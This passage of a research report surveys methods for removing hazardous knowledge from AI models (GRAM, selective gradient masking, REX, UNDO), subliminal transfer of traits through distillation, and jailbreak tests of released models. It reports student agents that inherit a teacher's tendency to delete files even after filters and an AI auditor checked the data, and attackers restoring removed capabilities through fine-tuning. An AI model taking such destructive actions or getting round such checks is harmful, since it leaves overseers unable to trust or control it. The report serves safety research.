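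In a crude first attempt to remove virology this way, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words and word fragments, such as "influenza" and "PCR", in a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting the reserved neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of virology papers. A little retraining, including on two virology documents, repaired most of the damage and left a small effect that fell mainly on virology. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

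### Selective gradient masking on Wikipedia

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (the units that relate words to one another), which works out to about 1.7% of the model's weights.

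When an article was labelled as biology, the training program updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other text, it switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. It treated the remaining text as unlabelled and trained the whole model on it normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

The table compares the result with two kinds of filtering and with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a chosen subject. Each penalty is how much less computing an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. With a 99% penalty, it would need 1% of the computing.

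| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology text needed to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | about 6% | 92 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million tokens |

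The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they spent the training time saved by filtering on other articles. Gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%, though Shilov and colleagues also give the figure as 5%.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text to restore its knowledge of biology. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of all the biology in the original data. It needed seven times as much as the RMU model did, but no more than the strictly filtered model. Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all were equally weak on general knowledge. The masked model recovered biology faster at first than the model trained without biology articles, and then the two converged. Some of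 its knowledge was therefore probably easier to recover than the 92 million total suggests.

The stronger argument for masking over filtering is that it handles missing labels better. In an experiment with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage into the rest of the model fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

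The researchers also measured which weights the text would change if they applied no masks. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, which fits the absorption account. But the other weights changed almost as much in response to Spanish as to English, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish stayed in them.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, offer another explanation of why knowledge gathers in reserved neurons. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. For each article, every layer used the same 500 shared neurons plus 100 that the program assigned to that article from a pool of 8,000. The shared neurons were free to learn too, but updates from millions of other articles interfered with what they learned. An article's own neurons had less interference and picked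 up its unique facts first. Switching off an article's own neurons removed facts found only in that article and left facts that other articles repeated. A developer using this approach on a hazardous subject would therefore need to treat all the relevant articles as one source.

### GRAM: four subjects in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a module of a few extra neurons in every layer for each subject. The main part of the model is called the core.

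The researchers, most of them at the company AE Studio, trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules had 49.2 million parameters.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but in this experiment the core learned from it only half the time. For a fifth of the general text, the training program switched on one module at random so that the core would work with or without modules. After training, an operator can turn each module on or off independently. One training run therefore gives 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

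Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training, its compute ratio for virology is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means it does as well as the fully trained ordinary model. Even a model that has never seen a subject can score well above 0, because much of any specialised text is ordinary language. In a small test on children's stories, filtered models averaged 0.78 on the topics they had never seen, and GRAM averaged 0.77 with the modules for those topics turned off.

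The 800-million-parameter model also performed about as well as separately filtered models. With the virology module on, its ratio for virology was about 0.98. As the researchers gradually turned a module up, performance on its subject rose steadily and performance on general text hardly changed.

They then tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens from each. GRAM resisted roughly as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But this test simulates an attacker who has only 1.3% as much text on each subject as the model originally saw. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 305 million tokens to attack their filtered models.

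GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers hid half of the labels from a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as harmless, and the filtered model reached a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack. GRAM trained on the same text with every module switched on, and its ratio was 0.60 after the modules were removed. Its performance on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

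The missing labels in this test were random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that describe a dangerous method in unusual terms. Absorption may work less well if the labelled examples don't resemble the missed ones. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between permitted and removed subjects widened with size, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. But compute ratios are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. They point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and an attacker would care about the absolute level. The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from one run each.

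In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Moving knowledge within a finished model

GRAM and selective gradient masking require a developer to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. The layers of these models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each word or word fragment.

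REX adds eight new experts to each layer. They start as copies of the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. Additional training steers the router towards the new experts for hazardous text. The researchers then delete the new experts and use RMU to remove hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

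They tested REX on three open-weight models. The table shows how the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored on the WMDP biology questions and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on either.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts removed, then clean-up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
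| Cleaned model with new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Cleaned model fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Cleaned model fine-tuned with the new experts, which are then removed | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Putting the new experts back raised the biology score by 48.4 points, with no other change to the cleaned model. They were 3% of the experts in each layer (8 of 264), so this is strong evidence that a small set of weights can hold most of a hazardous capability.

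However, the rest of the model also kept much of the capability. Without the new experts but before the clean-up, it still scored 62.9%, or 38 points above guessing. The new experts could restore 48 points to the cleaned version. Together that makes 86 points, although the original model was only 58 above guessing. Unlike cadmium, knowledge can be in two places at once, so a dangerous module doesn't prove that the rest of the model is safe.

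REX also shows that the effect of later training depends greatly on who does it. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life sciences taken out. When they kept the new experts attached during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, as a developer would, the biology score rose only to 42.8%. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the experts, and fine-tuning without them brought the score back to 63.0%. The score of a model treated only with RMU rose higher still, from 44.1% to 78.3%. This fine-tuning wasn't meant to restore the hazardous knowledge, so a determined attacker might recover more.

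### The module as a residue

A GRAM virology module holds about 5% of the weights in the complete 800-million-parameter model and would take up about 98 megabytes if stored as 16-bit numbers. By calculation from the training settings, virology made up roughly 0.7% of all the training text but 13% of the text that changed the virology module, a concentration about 18 times as high. The rest of the text that changed the module was general text from the random switching.

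A developer knows where the module is and what it is for, whereas probably only about a tenth of the web documents that the Deep Ignorance filter removed were on the target subject. The developer can delete the module, just as they can delete filtered documents. Only the dangerous knowledge that leaked into the core then remains, so in that case concentrating the hazard makes it easier to control.

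But much of GRAM's appeal is that developers can keep the modules. Anthropic suggests that a vetted biosecurity laboratory could use a version with virology switched on. The module must then hold enough knowledge to be useful, which conflicts with strict isolation. Shilov and colleagues' standard Wikipedia model had an 85% penalty on biology even before the reserved weights were deleted. A looser variant cut this to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. GRAM has a similar trade-off, which developers can adjust by changing how often the core learns from hazardous text.

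A retained module is worth stealing, but a thief who takes a complete GRAM model gets little that an ordinary model wouldn't provide. The module creates a new risk mainly when the developer publishes the core and keeps the module private. Roland and colleagues suggest removing modules before an open release, and Jin and colleagues designed REX to produce a public version and a full version for authorised users. With the core public, a thief would need only the missing part, a file about one-sixteenth the size of the core.

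### How useful is a module without its core?

Roland and colleagues never tested a module without the core, so we can only infer what it would do. At each layer, a module takes the core's internal numbers as input and adds its own output to them, so it can't read text or produce words by itself. It would probably produce nonsense if attached to another model trained from a different random start, because that model would represent the same information with different numbers.

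An older design called DEMix offers indirect support. It gives each subject its own experts, with no large shared core that is always active. In the test on children's stories, it reached a compute ratio of only 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.95 for GRAM. Its experts had too little text to learn basic language. A GRAM module needs to learn even less basic language, because the core supplies it.

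A module stolen from a closed model is therefore probably of little use unless the thief also gets the core. If the core is published, the module should work immediately. It would probably also work with fine-tuned copies of that core, since Jin and colleagues' experts still worked after the clean-up had altered the rest of the model. The developer could train a new core that old modules don't fit, but people could keep using the published one.

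An attacker might not need to steal a module. Roland and colleagues also tested LoRA, which trains a small add-on for a finished model. They started with a model that had seen none of the four subjects and trained an add-on on virology papers from Europe PMC, a public repository. It reached a compute ratio of about 0.95, close to the GRAM module's 0.98. Anyone with the core, similar papers and modest computing power could probably make a substitute. A stolen module would be most valuable if the developer had trained it on text that outsiders can't easily get.

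### Entangled knowledge and untested conditions

Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues note that making vaccines and making biological weapons draw on overlapping expertise. In Jin and colleagues' tests on hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the score. Dangerous knowledge left in the core is harder to measure. If ordinary biology teaches much of what a weapon-maker needs, deleting the module won't remove that part.

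Most of the evidence comes from small models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Both Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which doesn't show whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure. Jin and colleagues used WMDP questions, which come closer to testing this but are multiple-choice.

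Roland and colleagues did not test the effects of training a GRAM model to follow instructions or using human ratings to improve its answers. Every commercial chatbot goes through such training. The REX results suggest that it could restore some of the removed knowledge unless the modules stay attached during training.

As with a filtered model, a user can still supply the missing knowledge. When Roland and colleagues posted a version of their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models could relearn or work out what they lacked. The reply was that the user would have to feed in a great deal of virology, and that the developer of a closed model could notice this and step in. The developer could not see this happening if the core were published.

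## Unlearning followed by distillation: what a student model inherits

Unlearning can leave much of the hazardous knowledge in a model's weights. One remedy is to distil the unlearned model into a new one, in the hope that the student learns only what still appears in the teacher's outputs.

Whether distillation leaves a hazard behind depends on the hazard. A capability, such as knowledge of virology, can stay in the teacher, but a behavioural trait, such as a tendency to delete files, can reach the student through text that never mentions it. Safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, can look intact in the student and still be fragile.

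### What unlearning leaves in the weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves as if it had lost a capability has really lost it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and treated Korean as the unwanted capability. They trained a second model on only the English text, as if a perfect filter had removed the Korean. They then trained the first model to copy the second model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

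When both models were then trained on Korean, the one that had previously known it learned much faster than the English-only model. Its weights evidently still held much of its Korean, although its outputs no longer showed it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The pattern was the same in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

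Many unlearning methods aim to make a model behave as if it had never seen the unwanted data. Here the imitation was almost perfect, but the capability still came back quickly, so improving the imitation is unlikely to be enough. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress the output while the model's internal activity still represents the knowledge. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes guarantees of forgetting as an open problem.

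*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) draws a finer distinction between concealed knowledge, which a prompt or password can bring out, and erased knowledge, which prompts alone cannot recover. By this definition, circuit breaking conceals knowledge and RMU erases it, even though a little further training can bring back some of what RMU erased. Refusal training would count as concealment, because a clever prompt can sometimes get round it. Erasure in this sense may be enough for a closed model, but not for an open-weight one, which users can train further.

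### Unlearn, add noise, distil

The third model in the Korean experiment had an ideal teacher, which a developer could get only by filtering the data and training from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning, using three methods, including RMU. For each teacher, they trained a fresh student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain much more information than the text alone.

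The students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. A student with random starting weights starts with no knowledge of Korean. It learns from the teacher's outputs, which carry little of the teacher's Korean ability when the teacher suppresses it.

The student's resistance depends on how well unlearning worked on the teacher. In arithmetic, the best unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted skills and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. RMU left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant.

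Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the model. The result is the teacher.
2. The developer copies the teacher, shrinks every weight in the copy and adds random noise.
3. The developer trains the damaged copy to match the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the training data once.

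The second step follows this formula:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the developer shrinks each weight to 40% of its old value and adds 0.06 times a random number. Setting both α and β to 1 discards the old weights completely. In the experiments, α mattered much more than β, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

A higher α makes the unwanted capability harder to restore, but the copy then needs more training to recover. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the compute used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking every document.

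The 60–80% figure can't include training the original model, which alone would take at least as much computing as training a model on filtered data. UNDO therefore saves computing only for a developer who already has the original model.

The results for hazardous knowledge are more modest. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an existing open-weight model, and tested it on the WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made the unlearning harder to reverse in every configuration, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data. They expect developers with more data and computing to avoid the problem, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

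Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a Deep Ignorance model as the teacher, so the hazardous biology was missing from the start. Their student was an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned it. After distillation, the student scored 31.3% on the proxy questions, against 28.1% for the same model treated with RMU. When both were then fine-tuned on school mathematics, the distilled student's score rose only to 32.0%, while the RMU model's rose to 36.3%. The distilled student did worse on general tests, averaging 51.4% against 56.9%. Because mathematics is unrelated to biology, the fine-tuning result is evidence about ordinary later fine-tuning, but only weak evidence about a deliberate attack.

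When distillation works this way, the student model is cleaner than its source, the reverse of fly ash. The unwanted capability stays in the teacher and the original model, but the teacher is no more dangerous than the original, so the enrichment factor is at most 1. A developer who has released neither model can delete both. If the original is already public, though, it remains available even after the clean student is trained.

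### Traits that pass through harmless data

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to owls and fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on what was left. The student then favoured owls too. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

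A student can inherit more worrying traits than a liking for owls. Nature Asia, the publisher's press service, reports in its Japanese summary that a student trained on a misaligned teacher's number sequences gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1.

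Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the numbers inside the teacher by a roughly constant amount, called a steering vector, which slightly changes the digits the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can predict those digits better by learning a similar shift, which also makes it prefer cats. Cancelling the learned shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. In a model with different weights, the same digits may not correspond to the same shift.

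This may also explain why a student can inherit a trait but not a capability. To learn Korean, a student needs vocabulary and grammar that hardly appear in the outputs of a teacher that has unlearned it. A student that started from the same base model as its teacher already has a concept of cats, so a small change is enough to alter its preference for them.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether the effect extends to agents, models that use software tools to act. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. This teacher model then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and compiling reports. The researchers discarded every plan that matched one of 25 deletion-related patterns or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of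 the original model on the rest.

They tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or do something reversible. They also trained a control student, whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with a reversible action in place of each deletion. In one test the model only stated a plan, while in the other it could investigate first and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

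| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, actions carried out | Runs that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The largest difference, 34.3 percentage points between the first and last rows, overstates how much of the trait passed on, because fine-tuning on short, decisive plans makes a model commit to an action sooner regardless of its teacher's preferences. The 20.0-point gap between the two students in the second test is a better measure.

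Even that figure is imprecise, because each average covers only three training runs. In the plan-only test, the three students chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials.

Checking the training data more closely didn't help. Another AI model, which had correctly flagged five destructive plans written without any of the filtered words, read all 1,200 plans from the three runs and removed one. Students trained on what remained chose a destructive action in 41.8% of trials.

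The filter may itself have passed on part of the teacher's preference for deletion. It removed 39% to 84% of the deletion-prone teachers' plans but almost none of the control teachers', so which tasks remained could reflect that preference. Students tended to be more destructive when the filter had removed more plans, although a stronger preference in the teacher would produce the same pattern.

### How much of a trait passes on

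In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how a student's behaviour changes as its teacher becomes less safe. They weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter models to five degrees and had each version answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained students only on these answers, then put 100 harmful requests to teachers and students and counted how many got an unsafe answer.

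Their transfer ratio divides the student's rise by the teacher's rise. For the most heavily weakened version of Qwen2.5, the teacher's answer rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student answered 60%, compared with 6% for a control student trained on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same kind of prompts. The ratio is (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4) = 0.61. The teacher loses nothing, so the ratio doesn't describe how a fixed quantity is divided, as the transfer coefficient for a metal does.

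| Teacher | Unsafe answers, teacher | Unsafe answers, student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, partly weakened | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2, most weakened | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, partly weakened | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5, most weakened | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Llama-2 students stayed almost as safe as the control until their teacher answered more than 90% of harmful requests, whereas Qwen2.5 students became steadily less safe as their teachers answered more of these requests. A developer therefore can't assume that a slightly compromised teacher is safe to distill from just because that was true of another model family. The highest Llama-2 figure is less reliable than the others because 19% of that teacher's answers were garbled.

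### Does the student need the same base model?

All of König and colleagues' students shared a base model with their teacher. Dang and colleagues also tried a Llama teacher with Qwen students. The average rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but the rate for one of the three students fell to 3.6%, so this is weak evidence of transfer between model families.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied the question more systematically, using small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. When the training data were number sequences, 97% of students that shared their teacher's base model preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students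 beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. A shared base therefore made a large difference in this setting, though it was not necessary.

That difference disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Every student acquired some of the preference, and those that shared the teacher's base model did not consistently acquire more of it. Part of the reason is that a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in contexts where it would never write the word. When the researchers left animal names out of the training signal, the effect fell sharply.

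This matters for UNDO, which also uses the teacher's probabilities and starts the student as a damaged copy of the teacher. Both choices could help traits pass from teacher to student. Lee and colleagues measured capabilities, so their results don't show that UNDO would remove an unwanted habit.

Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of adding a LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so Nief and colleagues' title is too sweeping.

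Their results on context are more useful to a tester. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on number sequences from a teacher that liked wolves, using a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that called the model ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, compared with 8.9% before any fine-tuning. A tester who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the trait had not passed on.

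### Copying a safer teacher's refusals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* that training a student model on a careful teacher's answers can make the student less safe. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three open-weight models on those answers. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave an unsafe answer 3.1% of the time.

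| Student | Unsafe answers before | After copying all answers | After copying simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase was too small to be statistically significant, but repeated runs confirmed the other two increases. Gemma became less safe than both its teacher and what it had been before distillation. Most of this hazard can't have come from the teacher, so the closest parallel is the dioxins that form as an incinerator's gas cools.

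Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to "boundary" answers, in which the teacher, o1-mini, discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. An AI judge classified a third of the teacher's answers this way. A student can copy the willingness to engage without learning where to stop. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, and roughly halved Gemma's unsafe answers compared with training on all the teacher's answers. The models' scores on school mathematics still fell.

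Shang and colleagues had more success by having the student write the text it learned from. Their teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its original training data. In one version, the student learned from responses the teacher wrote. In the other, the student wrote the responses and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. The second approach lets the teacher correct mistakes the student actually makes, including unsafe openings the teacher would never write.

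The researchers measured unsafe answers before and after fine-tuning each model on school mathematics:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after standard safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student with standard safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student that learned from the teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student that learned from corrections to its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% |

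Both distilled students looked almost perfectly safe at first, but harmless fine-tuning weakened one student's safety about three times as much as the other's. The method that produced the more resistant student also helped larger students from another model family, though less. Its advantage disappeared when at least 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, so someone trying to remove the safeguard could probably still do so.

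### Testing the student

Given these results, a clean training set is poor evidence that a student is safe. Better data checks may help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that, in its test cases, finds and blocks hidden traits without reducing performance on the intended task. But the filter and the AI auditor in the agent study both missed the problem, and Dang and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour of teacher and student directly.

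The choice of test also matters. The destructive student scored 65.7% on MMLU, close to the original model's 68.4%, so a general test would have revealed little. Students also mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion. The trait appeared when the instructions left the choice open, as they often do in real work.

Testing for the teacher's known faults may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when students were trained on data from teachers with different favourite colours, preferences also spread to similar colours. If unsafe habits behave the same way, a tester who knows that a teacher tends to delete files should also check the student for related actions, such as closing accounts. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that testers should repeat these checks under several system prompts.

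Each student also needs its own test. Dang and colleagues ran the same procedure three times, and one of the resulting students was nearly seven times as destructive as another. A developer who tests one student and releases another, or retrains after testing, can't rely on the earlier result. If the weights will be public, the test should include further fine-tuning, because that separated Shang and colleagues' two distilled students.

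## Copies outside the developer's safeguards: distillation campaigns and modified open models

In the distillation experiments above, the same researchers controlled the teacher and the student. When a competitor distils a model without permission, the teacher's developer has no say in how the competitor trains or releases the student, or in which safeguards it has. The developer of an open-weight model has a similar problem, because anyone can download the weights, change them and publish the result with whatever safeguards they choose.

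### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it alleged that three Chinese developers had used Claude anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and had trained their own models on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
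|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, politically safe rewordings |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these attributions.

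In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a still larger campaign, in a letter seen by Reuters. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said, for example, that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

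OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By late October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The article adds that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

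Some details in the agencies' advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out too late to have been distilled by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on individual entries in the lists.

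### The replies

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry defended the country's AI industry, calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July, Beijing had already accused US firms of training their models on Chinese ones, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Alibaba did not respond to questions from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about the June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

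Both sides agree that distillation is ordinary. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the use of false accounts and violations of terms of service, which the ministry's argument that distillation is common practice doesn't address. An open letter on open-weight models, which Microsoft (2026) published in August, similarly defends distillation as a technique but accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, to be handled through targeted legal and commercial rules.

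In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) raises the more useful objection that policymakers should ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to about 16 billion tokens, while a large model's first stage of training uses trillions. Since models acquire most of their core knowledge in that first stage, a Chinese model's knowledge of virology probably comes from its developer's own training data, and Claude's answers about coding would contribute very little to it.

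Cybersecurity is different because the campaigns concentrated on writing code and using software tools over many steps, skills that hacking also requires. A student model could therefore become better at attacking computers even if its teacher never answered a harmful request.

### Do the copied models lack safeguards?

Anthropic writes that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and later, more cautiously, that they are unlikely to retain them. It offers no measurements, but part of the claim follows from how the safeguards work. Anthropic's filters and account monitoring run on its own servers, so distillation doesn't copy them into the student model. A student can learn to refuse from the teacher's text, but the o1-mini experiments showed that this is unreliable. The company that trains the student can also add its own safety training, and testing would be needed to show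 whether it has.

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested three DeepSeek models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get round a model's refusals. The most secure of the three answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) also found the safeguards of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro brittle in tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

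Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that had no openly malicious wording and involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.

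These models do have safeguards, but there is good evidence that their safeguards are weaker than those of American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights with no external safeguards, and ran the American models with their developers' external filters switched on. This comparison fairly reflects what users of each model would encounter, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the refusals trained into the weights.

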